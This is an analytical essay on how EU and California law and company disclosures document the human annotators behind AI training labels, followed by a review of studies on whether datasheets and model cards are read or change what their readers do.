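For years, companies that train chatbots could publish as much or as little as they liked, and they had no reviewers to ask why they omitted the number of annotators, as a researcher might. The European Union and California now have laws on documenting training data. Both laws mention labels, but their provisions on data don't mention the people who supply the labels. Companies' voluntary accounts of those people have become much less detailed since 2022.

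### Labelling procedures in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to choose employees or decide who gets credit. Article 10 covers the data behind these systems. The July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page lists annotation and labelling as data-preparation steps, alongside cleaning and aggregation. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must manage these steps in a way that suits the system's purpose. They must also formulate their assumptions about what the data measure, look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and identify gaps in the data.

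Article 10 requires datasets to be "sufficiently representative", but the only people it mentions in this connection are those on whom the system will be used. Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants. It trained the program on 10,000 CVs from across the EU, half from men and half from women, and twelve recruiters at one agency in Munich scored each CV for suitability. The dataset represents applicants well, but Article 10 has no specific test for whether those twelve recruiters can judge what an employer in Portugal or Finland wants.

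A careful provider could still discover how the recruiters influenced the scores through its other duties. If it writes down what the scores measure, it should notice that "suitable" means suitable to one agency. If it looks for bias, it may find that the recruiters gave people lower scores for career breaks. But Article 10 also requires data to be as free of errors as possible, which could hide that influence. When two recruiters give a CV four out of five and a third gives it two, a provider may treat the lower score as an error and delete it.

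Providers also have to write technical documentation. The required contents, on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, include "datasheets" describing the training data, with its provenance, scope and main characteristics, how the provider obtained and selected it, and the "labelling procedures". So EU law names datasheets, though it doesn't adopt Gebru and colleagues' questions. For the ranking program, the entry on labelling might read:

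> Three raters scored each CV from 1 to 5 using a written guide, and we kept the median score. A supervisor checked one CV in twenty.

This describes a procedure but not who the raters were or how the company chose them. A regulator might decide that "procedures" includes hiring and screening, but the annex leaves this unclear.

The public has no general right to see this documentation, which is for regulators and the bodies that assess systems. Article 13 also requires providers to give some information to the organisations that use their systems, and the appliedAI Institute's *Data documentation* guide links good dataset records to this requirement.

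None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days earlier because the technical standards weren't ready. According to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. A system lawfully on the market by the relevant date can stay there without new obligations unless its design changes significantly. If the company first sells its ranking program in November 2027, it may never have to document how the recruiters scored the CVs.

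The amendments also affect what a provider can ask its annotators. Companies may use specially protected information, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. A provider that wanted to know whether recruiters from different ethnic groups scored applicants differently would have to justify asking the recruiters their ethnicity.

### What the public learns about general-purpose models

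Different rules cover general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out what information three audiences can get. The AI Office and national authorities can request technical documentation on how the company trained and tested the model. Companies that build products on the model get enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, though trade secrets remain protected. The public gets a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training".

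Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. They still have to publish the summary.

Companies write the summary on a form from the AI Office. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) begins with sections identifying the provider and the model, then covers the kinds of data and their overall size. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the form as a "common minimal baseline". The form's purpose is to increase transparency about content. For example, a novelist can use a summary to look for signs that a company copied her books, but she has no particular reason to care who ranked the chatbot's answers.

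This emphasis on content suits the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of unlabelled text. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* explains that human labour comes in later, when people label examples for fine-tuning and evaluate the model's outputs. The labels are a tiny share of the data by volume, so a summary organised by size can cover nearly all the data but include almost nothing about annotators.

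### California asks about labels

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It applies to systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small companies. It also covers companies that fine-tune someone else's model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026). A start-up whose three employees rate 500 answers to improve an existing chatbot may therefore have to publish a summary.

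Section 3111 of the California Civil Code lists the twelve required topics, one of which mentions labels directly. Developers must describe the types of data points in their datasets, which for labelled datasets means "the types of labels used". A company that had 50 people in Manila compare 200,000 pairs of chatbot replies could fully meet this requirement by writing "labels showing which of two replies a person preferred", without mentioning Manila or the 50 people.

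Some other topics could reveal a little more about annotators. Developers must give the sources or owners of their datasets and say whether they bought or licensed them, so a company that bought ready-made preference data might name the vendor. A company that hired the vendor's staff to label its own model's replies could reasonably answer that it hadn't bought a dataset. Developers must also say whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why. Deleting the labels of annotators who disagreed with the majority would presumably count, although "we removed low-quality data" would probably be a sufficient answer.

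The list is "not limited to" these topics, so developers may describe their annotators, but they have little incentive to. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that the law leaves "high-level" undefined and has no enforcement mechanism of its own. The state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

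| Document | What the law requires on labels or training | Who can see it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for high-risk systems (EU) | Labelling procedures | Regulators and assessment bodies | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Technical documentation for general-purpose models (EU) | The training and testing process | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | August 2025 |
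| Information for companies that build on a general-purpose model (EU) | Enough to understand its capabilities and limitations | Those companies | August 2025 |
| Summary of training content (EU) | The content used for training | Everyone | August 2025 |
| High-level summary (California) | Types of labels | Everyone | January 2026 |

None of the provisions behind these five documents explicitly calls for the number of annotators, where they live or how the company selected them. The document that covers labelling procedures comes closest, but the public can't demand it and no company has to write it for another year.

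### xAI's challenge to the California law

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it. It mainly argues that the state is violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which would require California to show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that the law closely fits that reason. xAI also argues that the law is too vague. In a court memorandum, it claimed that information about its datasets is a trade secret, so forcing the company to publish it amounts to taking private property.

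California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which call for a test that is easier for the law to pass. Its lawyers say the law requires only broad descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified any trade secret it would have to reveal. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, has sided with the state. In a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues that a relaxed test should apply to laws that help accurate information about products reach the public.

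In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while xAI's case continues. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which is subject to a less strict test, and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit court of appeals heard arguments on 18 November. By 28 November it hadn't published a decision, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The law stays in force in the meantime. The appeal is only about temporary relief, so a decision would leave the constitutional questions open.

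California argues, among other things, that summaries help people work out where a system's biases might come from. That would be a good reason to ask about annotators, whose judgements are one possible source, but the law doesn't ask about them. Nobody would therefore learn who trained Grok if the state won. A victory for xAI could matter more, because a court that rejects a request for broad descriptions would probably be just as sceptical of a future law requiring companies to disclose annotators' countries and screening tests. At the hearing, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

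### What companies said in 2022 and what they say now

*Decoding Alignment* is the best comparison of companies' own accounts. It covers the public documents for six families of language models from five companies, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, and uses the same ten questions for each. One question is about how annotators are hired, selected and prepared.

| Models | Fullest account of the annotators | Later documents, to August 2025 |
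|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | 2022: about 40 contractors, with hiring channels, screening, demographics and the full guidelines | Nothing further on hiring or selection |
| Anthropic's Claude | 2022: crowdworkers in the United States, with hiring channels, selection and demographics, and extracts from the guidelines | "Several data work platforms" manage the workers |
| Meta's Llama | 2023: a series of entrance tests, but no number of annotators and no demographics | Vendors supply some data |
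| Google's Gemini | 2023: "certain" projects consider diversity in gender, age and ethnicity | Nothing further |
| Google's Gemma | "Human raters" compared replies | Nothing further |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Annotators ranked replies | Labelling criteria, but nothing on the annotators |

The change is clearest at Anthropic. In its 2022 paper, the company reported that it hired mainly through MTurk, admitted workers with the platform's "Master" qualification, and later added people from Upwork. All the workers lived in the United States, and 68 per cent were White. Men and women were about equally represented, roughly 80 per cent were 45 or younger, and more than 70 per cent had a degree. A company in India considering the model could see from this that nobody living in India had helped choose its answers.

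In its 2024 document for Claude 3, Anthropic wrote that it works with several platforms, which are responsible for "engaging and managing data workers". It listed the workers' tasks, including choosing the outputs they prefer and testing the model for weaknesses. The 2025 document for Claude 4 has a similar statement. The Indian company would learn that people still do this work, but not how many there are, which countries they live in or how the platforms choose them.

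Those details were especially important in 2022, because Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which made the labelling a descriptive task in Röttger and colleagues' terms. From Claude 2 on, Anthropic put more emphasis on a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge replies. This may well reduce the influence of individual annotators, but it increases the influence of whoever wrote the principles, as detailed guidelines do. For half of the six model families, *Decoding Alignment* found no statement about who had chosen the model's objectives.

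Meta reports that annotators made about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. If each took three minutes, the work took 70,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 39 people. A reader can't tell whether Meta used 40 people or 4,000, so the effective number of annotators is unknown. Meta describes entrance tests of reading, writing and agreement with its own standards for the people who wrote model answers, but it isn't clear whether those who compared replies took them too.

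Google's statement about diversity has the same weakness, because the "certain" projects it covers may not include the one that produced the preference data. Google also says that its data collection follows best practices based on guidelines from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. This describes how Google treats workers, and readers can't learn anything about the annotator pool from it.

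*Decoding Alignment* also grades each answer from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete by the standards of open science). Only the early documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta scored well, and the quality then fell sharply. The grades are one person's judgement, and companies may have published details in places the survey didn't cover. The survey stops before the models of 2026, so companies could have become more open since, though the training-data summaries they now publish show little evidence of this.

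### Labels that move from one company to another

Even a full account of a company's own annotators would omit people who labelled data the company got from elsewhere. Meta initially used public preference datasets for Llama 2 while it collected its own. These included about 160,000 comparisons that Anthropic had released, data from OpenAI, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange. The American crowdworkers Anthropic hired in 2022 therefore had some influence on Meta's model.

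Anthropic similarly trained its reward models, which score possible replies, on data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before using its crowdworkers' comparisons. It took users' votes as the sign of a better answer. The voters were what McMillan-Major and Bender call "found" annotators. Nobody hired them, tested them or asked their age, and they may have voted for an answer because it was funny.

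Released data is valuable for documentation. Among the developers of the six model families, only Anthropic has published its preference data. When Meta reused those comparisons, anyone could find out who had made them from the 2022 paper. The other developers' preference data is private, so outsiders can't check what the companies say about it or have a sample relabelled to see whether other people would agree with the original labels.

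### Why the accounts got shorter

Secrecy is one likely reason. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* argues that developers used to disclose more about training data and became secretive to gain a competitive advantage and avoid liability. Copyright lawsuits give them a reason to withhold details about the books and news articles they use, but publishing annotators' ages or countries would do little to help a copyright plaintiff.

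*Decoding Alignment* suggests three other explanations. Companies now focus their reports on new abilities, such as reasoning and using tools. They may have nothing new to say about human feedback, because the methods have hardly changed. Models also now produce much of the training data. Meta wrote in 2024 that models generated most of its data for the later stages of Llama 3's training.

The first two explanations are weak when applied to annotators. A company can use the same method as in 2022 with completely different people, and only a new description would reveal the change. The third is stronger, and human preferences may now play a small part for some models. But Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and 4 list choosing preferred outputs among the tasks of its data workers, so at least one leading company was still using human preferences in 2025.

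Workers have supplied some of the missing information themselves. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Eighty-seven per cent said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Of those who had a target time for each task, more than half thought it was often too short to do the work accurately. The median wage was $15 an hour. People with complaints may have been keener to take part, so the true rates could be lower. Still, a buyer would want to know these facts about label quality, and companies don't have to include them in their summaries of training data.

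### What the new summaries contain

According to Popular AI, OpenAI's California summary divides its data into broad groups, including public material, partnership data, synthetic data, and information from users and "human trainers". The company says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI's summary also names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material.

OpenAI's compulsory summary therefore contains much less information about annotators than the InstructGPT paper, which the company published voluntarily in 2022. The summary also covers all of OpenAI's systems together, so even if it named the trainers' countries, readers couldn't tell who had worked on which model.

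The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford University project, scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that training data was still among the least transparent areas in the index's December 2025 edition, especially how companies acquire the data and what its characteristics are. This finding covers training data in general, and a company could disclose its web sources but not its annotators, or the reverse.

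### Reasons, secrets and short summaries

Orr doubts that more detailed summaries of this kind would make companies accountable. Someone who knows what is in a dataset still doesn't know why the company put it there, and without knowing the reasons, it is hard to object to the choice. Orr adds that people make datasets through a series of improvised decisions, then document the process as a tidy sequence of steps. Orr (2024), an earlier study based on interviews with dataset creators, likewise found that datasets reflect their makers' personal judgements and trade-offs, within the limits their organisations set.

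An invented entry shows how this applies to annotators. Suppose a company published the following:

> About 900 people in six countries compared pairs of replies in 2026. All worked for outside vendors, and two thirds lived in Kenya or the Philippines. We admitted only people who agreed with our staff on at least 75 per cent of test items.

This is far more than the public gets now, but it still wouldn't satisfy Orr, because it leaves out the company's reasons. The company may have chosen Kenya and the Philippines because many people there speak English, because wages are low or because its vendor had offices there. It may have set the pass mark at 75 per cent after a careful trial or because 90 per cent left it with too few people. A critic needs to know which, since a pass mark based on a trial is easier to defend than one picked to fill a quota. Companies can give such reasons, as OpenAI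 did in 2022 when it explained why it hadn't hired by demographic background.

However, a company can invent reasons more easily than facts. If it has to explain its choice of country a year later, it can write "strong language skills" whatever the real reason was, which would be the kind of tidy story Orr criticises. A dated log of decisions, kept during the work, would be harder to tidy up. It could record each version of the guidelines, each change to the entrance test and the reason given at the time.

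The case for short summaries is that they are a realistic minimum. Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1* argues that a universal standard has to meet different needs from a guide to best practice. It says that minimal information about data sources won't be enough for full accountability, but that other forms of regulation depend on it. This argument is sound and applies well to small companies, which could write the three sentences above in a few minutes but might struggle to keep a detailed log. It supports adding a few facts about annotators to the existing summaries rather than leaving them out.

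Trade secrecy is a better objection to some disclosures than to others. xAI has told the court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. A list of useful websites might save a competitor months of work. The number of annotators and their countries would help a competitor very little, and OpenAI and Anthropic both published such facts in 2022. The name of a good vendor would help more, and the full guidelines would probably help most, because they define in detail what the company considers a good answer.

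Companies could therefore publish the basic facts and give the guidelines and the log only to regulators. In the EU, the AI Office can already request the technical documentation of most general-purpose models, and it must keep any trade secrets in it confidential.

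## Do dataset users consult these documents?

Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets partly so that people would choose more suitable datasets. Even a good description of the annotators helps only if a user opens the document, understands it, chooses differently because of it, and ends up with a better system. Choosing differently may mean rejecting the dataset, paying for new labels, or making narrower claims.

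The editors in Lagos could fail at any of these steps. They might download the comments without opening the data statement, or read that no annotator was known to understand Nigerian Pidgin without realising how many of the comments are in Pidgin. They might see the problem but have no money for new labels. Or they might pay for new labels and find that their filter still deletes harmless jokes because the guidelines were at fault. Evidence that people open these documents therefore doesn't show that the documents change what they do.

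### An experiment with 23 engineers

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, ran the most direct test of how a datasheet affects its reader. About half of the 23 participants worked with machine learning, and most of the others were students. Each spent about 25 minutes on the same problem, in which a chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces in its security footage, and later to recognise repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour.

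Boyd gave all 23 participants a description of the problem and 171 photographs of faces. About 71 per cent of the photographs appeared to show men, and 89 per cent white people. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also got a datasheet. Everyone thought aloud while working, and Boyd didn't tell them beforehand that the study was about ethics.

Ten of the eleven people opened the datasheet without being prompted. Three remarked on its length and looked at something else, but came back to it when they had questions about the data.

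Seven of the eleven people with a datasheet (64 per cent) raised an ethical problem unprompted, such as the shortage of darker-skinned faces, compared with four of the twelve without one (33 per cent). With groups this small, there would be about a 15 per cent chance of a gap at least this large in the datasheet's favour even if it made no difference. Boyd adds that people without a datasheet may have noticed the same problems but not thought them worth mentioning.

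The recordings are better evidence than the totals. Four people first raised a problem while reading the datasheet. One read that the photographs came from Photobucket, a photo-sharing site, and concluded that the faces would reflect whoever uses the site. That sentence of the datasheet did not mention ethics. This is encouraging for records of annotators, which also consist mostly of plain facts that readers have to interpret.

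There is also a little evidence on whether datasheets affect the choice of dataset. Four people suggested replacing the dataset, and all four had a datasheet. If the datasheet had no effect, there was only about a 4 per cent chance that all four would be in that group. But Boyd could have made many such comparisons, and at least one was likely to look striking by chance. One person without a datasheet went further and considered stopping the project altogether. Participants were also only making a plan, so they could suggest a replacement without missing a deadline or explaining a delay to a manager.

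Afterwards, Boyd interviewed the participants and ended by asking whether they had noticed any ethical or legal problems. By then, all twelve people without a datasheet had named at least one. A colleague who asks the right question may therefore provide much of the benefit of a datasheet. However, these participants could see that most of the faces were white and male. Nobody can tell from a file of labelled comments that the annotators all lived in Britain, so asking about annotators helps only if there is a record of who they were.

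One participant was reassured just by the datasheet's existence, taking it as a sign that someone had probably already discussed the concerns. This participant then read it critically, but a busier person might have settled for the reassurance.

People probably open these documents less often in ordinary work than participants did in the study. Participants had only a few things to look at, a researcher was listening, and they got a $40 gift card for an hour's session. The study also took place in July 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, when many people were already thinking about racial bias and policing.

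### Glancing at the page, then asking a colleague

Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) learned more about everyday habits in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*. They interviewed 14 people at a large technology company twice, and between the interviews asked them to fill in a datasheet for a dataset they had recently worked with. They were mainly interested in people who write documentation, and they say their study isn't an evaluation of datasheets. But the interviewees also talked about how they and their colleagues read documentation.

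One person said that most people "glance at the wiki page" and then arrange a meeting to ask questions. Another had tried to learn as much as possible from a colleague who was about to retire. Several trusted the code that produces a dataset more than any description of it, because descriptions go out of date.

These accounts suggest that people open documents but don't read them closely, though no one observed how the colleagues used the wiki page. The accounts are also weak evidence of how common this is, because they come from 14 people at one company and are about internal wikis and notes.

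If a colleague made a dataset, asking them is a sensible way to find out about it. Asking works less well for a public dataset, whose creators may be at another organisation or may have forgotten the details. Code doesn't replace documentation either, because a script can show that the creators took a majority vote but not that four Nigerian applicants failed the entrance test.

Several interviewees consulted documentation mainly to find out whether company policy allowed them to use a dataset. Someone can read a page carefully for that purpose and still skip everything about annotators. They may then use a permitted dataset whose labels don't suit their project.

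Still, some of them had learned to value documentation. One team had developed a model on a dataset with no record of where it came from, and a member called the data useless for that reason. The team then began writing short datasheets. Another interviewee expected datasheets to be very useful for finding a suitable dataset, but this was a prediction, and people often read less than they plan to.

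Some users may consult a datasheet only after something has gone wrong. Gebru and colleagues cite research in which many practitioners looked first at their datasets when trying to fix problems such as bias. By then it is too late to avoid the dataset, but a record of annotators could still help explain the problem.

### What readers understand

Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed forms for documenting data, models and AI systems, and 22 studies of how such forms work in practice. For 26 of the forms, including datasheets and the original data statement, their table lists only a feasibility analysis, meaning someone showed that the form could be filled in. It lists no evaluation for another four. They conclude that there is limited evidence directly linking documentation to better AI governance.

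There is more evidence on whether readers understand the documentation, and much of it is discouraging. In one study, people without technical training used documentation to judge a model's risks, and a significant proportion couldn't identify what the model was for. Other non-technical readers had trouble with measures of accuracy.

Readers also look for different things. When researchers developed a form for healthcare data, machine learning experts were most interested in what the dataset contained, while healthcare experts wanted to know about the diagnoses and how the data was collected.

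Facts about annotators may be easier to understand than most of a datasheet. A newspaper editor needs no training to understand "none of the annotators reads Nigerian Pidgin", but might not understand "Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45". Working out what a fact implies for a particular use is harder. An editor who reads that the annotators were aged 19 to 61 may not know whether older readers would have judged the comments differently.

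Many documents also leave out what their readers need. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, which found that the documentation of public datasets was "never sufficient" for the teams building models to understand the data. Users who repeatedly find these documents unhelpful have little reason to keep consulting them, which leaves creators who know this with little incentive to write better ones.

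*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories (2025)* examined the documentation of 100 of the most popular datasets on four repositories. Information on how to use a dataset was the most common, while the processes that generated the data were very poorly documented. So even a careful reader of these documents would often have learned little about how the labels were produced.

### Do fuller cards attract more users?

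Download counts cover far more people than any interview study. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Only 30.9 per cent had a dataset card containing any text, but those datasets accounted for 95.0 per cent of downloads. They averaged about 42 times as many downloads as the rest.

Datasets with more complete cards also tended to have more downloads. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0 per cent had all five sections that Hugging Face recommends, compared with 7.9 per cent of datasets with cards but no downloads.

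Documentation and popularity can go together even if users don't read the cards. Popularity can lead to documentation, because creators have more reason to write a card for a dataset that thousands of people already use. Both can also have a common cause, such as a famous laboratory that attracts users by its name and has staff to write cards.

Download counts don't measure readership either, because a program can fetch a dataset without anyone opening its page. If a team's training script does this every night for a month, it may add 30 downloads without anyone reading the page.

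The figures also depend heavily on just 82 datasets, which accounted for 80 per cent of all downloads. Many people probably choose these because others use them. To compare a new model with older ones, a researcher has to test it on the same data, whatever information is on the card about the annotators.

Yang and colleagues also tried to estimate how much usage instructions help a dataset. They trained a language model to predict a dataset's download ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the text of its card. When they deleted the instructions from 567 cards, the average predicted score fell from 0.3917 to 0.3732. No user saw the shortened cards, so the result shows only which kind of text the model associated with popularity. Yang and colleagues suggest a randomised trial as future work.

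### What happened when 42 models got better cards

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) came closer to such a trial in *What's documented in AI?*, but with models instead of datasets. A model card is a similar document that describes a trained model, its uses and its limitations. The researchers chose 42 fairly popular Hugging Face models that had no card or a very short one. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model, averaging about 600 words.

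They compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. The calculation was:

effect = change for models with new cards − change for the other models

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected all the models, such as a general rise in traffic.

They added the cards in two batches a week apart. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for the comparison models, so the estimated effect was almost zero. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 10.6 to 47.5 per cent, while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly.

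The Thanksgiving holiday doesn't convincingly explain the difference between the batches, though Liang and colleagues suggest it may have hidden an effect in the first. They uploaded the batches in the weeks beginning 7 and 14 November 2022, and Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both. With so few models, a handful that happened to become popular could have produced much of the rise in the second batch.

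If the rise was real, it may have happened because the new cards made the models easier to find or use, since model cards usually include instructions for getting started. People could have copied those instructions and ignored the limitations.

A useful data statement can reduce a dataset's downloads. Suppose ten organisations want to use the Lagos comments, and six of them need reliable labels for Pidgin. All ten would download the dataset if it had no data statement. If a statement shows the six that the labels don't suit their needs, they go elsewhere and downloads fall by 60 per cent. A study that measured success by downloads would count this as a failure, even though the statement kept six organisations from using unsuitable labels.

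Citation counts are also a poor measure of whether people read these documents. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements (2025)* uses them as evidence that datasheets and model cards are popular, noting that the papers that introduced them have more than 2,000 citations each. Those citations show that many researchers know of the proposals, but not that anyone has read the datasheet for a particular dataset.

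That paper mainly explores a more promising idea, turning the contents of datasheets and model cards into software requirements. For the Lagos newspaper, the fact that no annotator was known to understand Pidgin might become the requirement "Do not delete comments in Pidgin automatically until Pidgin speakers have checked the labels". An engineer can easily forget a fact read in a data statement, but has to deal with a requirement before the software is finished. This could help people who understand a document but don't act on it, though somebody still has to read the document first and see why the fact matters.

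### Has anyone tested the annotator questions?

None of the studies that come closest to measuring use tests whether information about annotators affects anybody's choice.

| Study | Design | What it is evidence about | Information about annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd | Experiment with 23 participants | Opening a datasheet and noticing problems, with a little on choice | None, because the photographs had no labels |
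| Heger and colleagues | Two interviews each with 14 practitioners | Opening and reading, by the interviewees' own account | Interviewees answered a question about labour, but nobody tested the answers on readers |
| Yang and colleagues | Analysis of 24,065 datasets | Whether cards and downloads go together | Part of some cards, with no separate estimate of its effect |
| Liang and colleagues | New cards for 42 models, with 92 for comparison | Whether better cards raise downloads | Not a test of dataset cards |

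In answer to the question about labour, Boyd's datasheet stated that no humans had been involved in collecting the data and that nobody had labelled it, so even participants who read all of it could not have learned anything about annotators.

Boyd's results still give some idea of what to expect. They show that a plain fact about where data came from can prompt a reader to think about who is missing. But bias in face recognition is well known, and one participant without a datasheet brought up a project about it almost immediately. Fewer people know that annotators' backgrounds can affect labels. A reader who thinks of labelling as a mechanical task may learn that all the annotators were students at one university and see nothing wrong.

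The position of the information probably matters as well. In Hugging Face's template, annotation is one of 17 suggested subsections. The section on biases and limitations, where a creator might explain why the choice of annotators matters, made up only 2.1 per cent of the text in the cards of the 100 most downloaded datasets.

### Do the documents help creators anyway?

Datasheets are also meant to make creators think, and some participants in the study by Heger and colleagues described this effect. One found the questions thought-provoking and began to consider other datasets while answering them. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study in which documentation helped teams discuss what they meant by gender and decide how to annotate it, before any outside user was involved.

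Other evidence is less favourable. Heger and colleagues' interviewees generally didn't connect the datasheet's questions with fairness or possible harm until the researchers prompted them. When asked whether there were tasks their dataset should never be used for, five gave some form of "no". Many gave very short answers, and one thought it possible to finish the datasheet with minimal information and "still be okay". The interviewees also wanted software to fill in as much as possible.

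Heger and colleagues did not test datasheets at their best. They sent all the questions in one 15-page Word document, without the usual advice on when to answer each one, and the datasets already existed. But many creators also document their datasets after making them. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making (2023)* notes that documentation is mainly a way of reflecting on data that already exists.

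If a team discovers a gap after the data has been labelled, it would have to pay different annotators for new labels to fix it. The team is more likely to add a sentence about limitations and publish the dataset as it is.

One remedy is to put the questions into the tools people already use. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* describes an attempt to nudge data scientists to consider the topics of a model card while they are developing the model. Winecoff and Bogen report that people who had to write documentation in a separate tool made more errors and were less likely to note ethical concerns.

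Even a creator who thinks carefully may lack the power to change anything. Winecoff and Bogen describe an ethnographic study of an organisation whose staff recognised, when they reflected on how they labelled data, that identity is complicated. The organisation still sorted people into fixed, mutually exclusive racial categories because business demands outweighed its employees' views. Similarly, an engineer might realise that a test excludes too many people but have no authority to change the vendor contract.

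So the questions can make some creators think, and occasionally affect what they label and how. But none of these studies compares the annotators hired when creators used a form with those hired when they didn't, so they can't show whether the annotator questions lead to better annotator pools.

### Do they help auditors?

Auditors have a much stronger reason to read these documents than ordinary users, because reading them is part of the job. They may be a company's own compliance staff, outside researchers or regulators. Winecoff and Bogen argue that documentation is especially important to an audit of how an organisation works, because nobody can learn that by examining the finished system. The same is clearly true of annotators, since examining the system doesn't reveal who labelled the data or how they were recruited.

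The argument explains why auditors need records, but it doesn't show that they use them. There is some evidence of use by researchers who analyse other people's records. Maurer and colleagues studied annotators' backgrounds this way, and *Decoding Alignment* compares companies' documents. Many casual users could learn from these findings without opening the original records.

These examples support detailed records more than short summaries. Maurer and colleagues needed the individual labels, linked to anonymous annotators, and a paragraph describing the pool as diverse would not have helped them. An auditor can also work through a much longer document than an engineer who has to choose quickly between several datasets. The record could therefore begin with a few sentences for users on who labelled the data and which uses to avoid, then give the flow counts and assignment rules for people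 with time to study them.

A record can mislead an auditor who cannot check it. Winecoff and Bogen report that people short of time sometimes copy text from another system's documentation, and that some public documents give the wrong licence. A wrong licence is fairly easy to discover because the original terms are usually available, but a false annotator count is much harder to catch without the label file or the platform's payment records.
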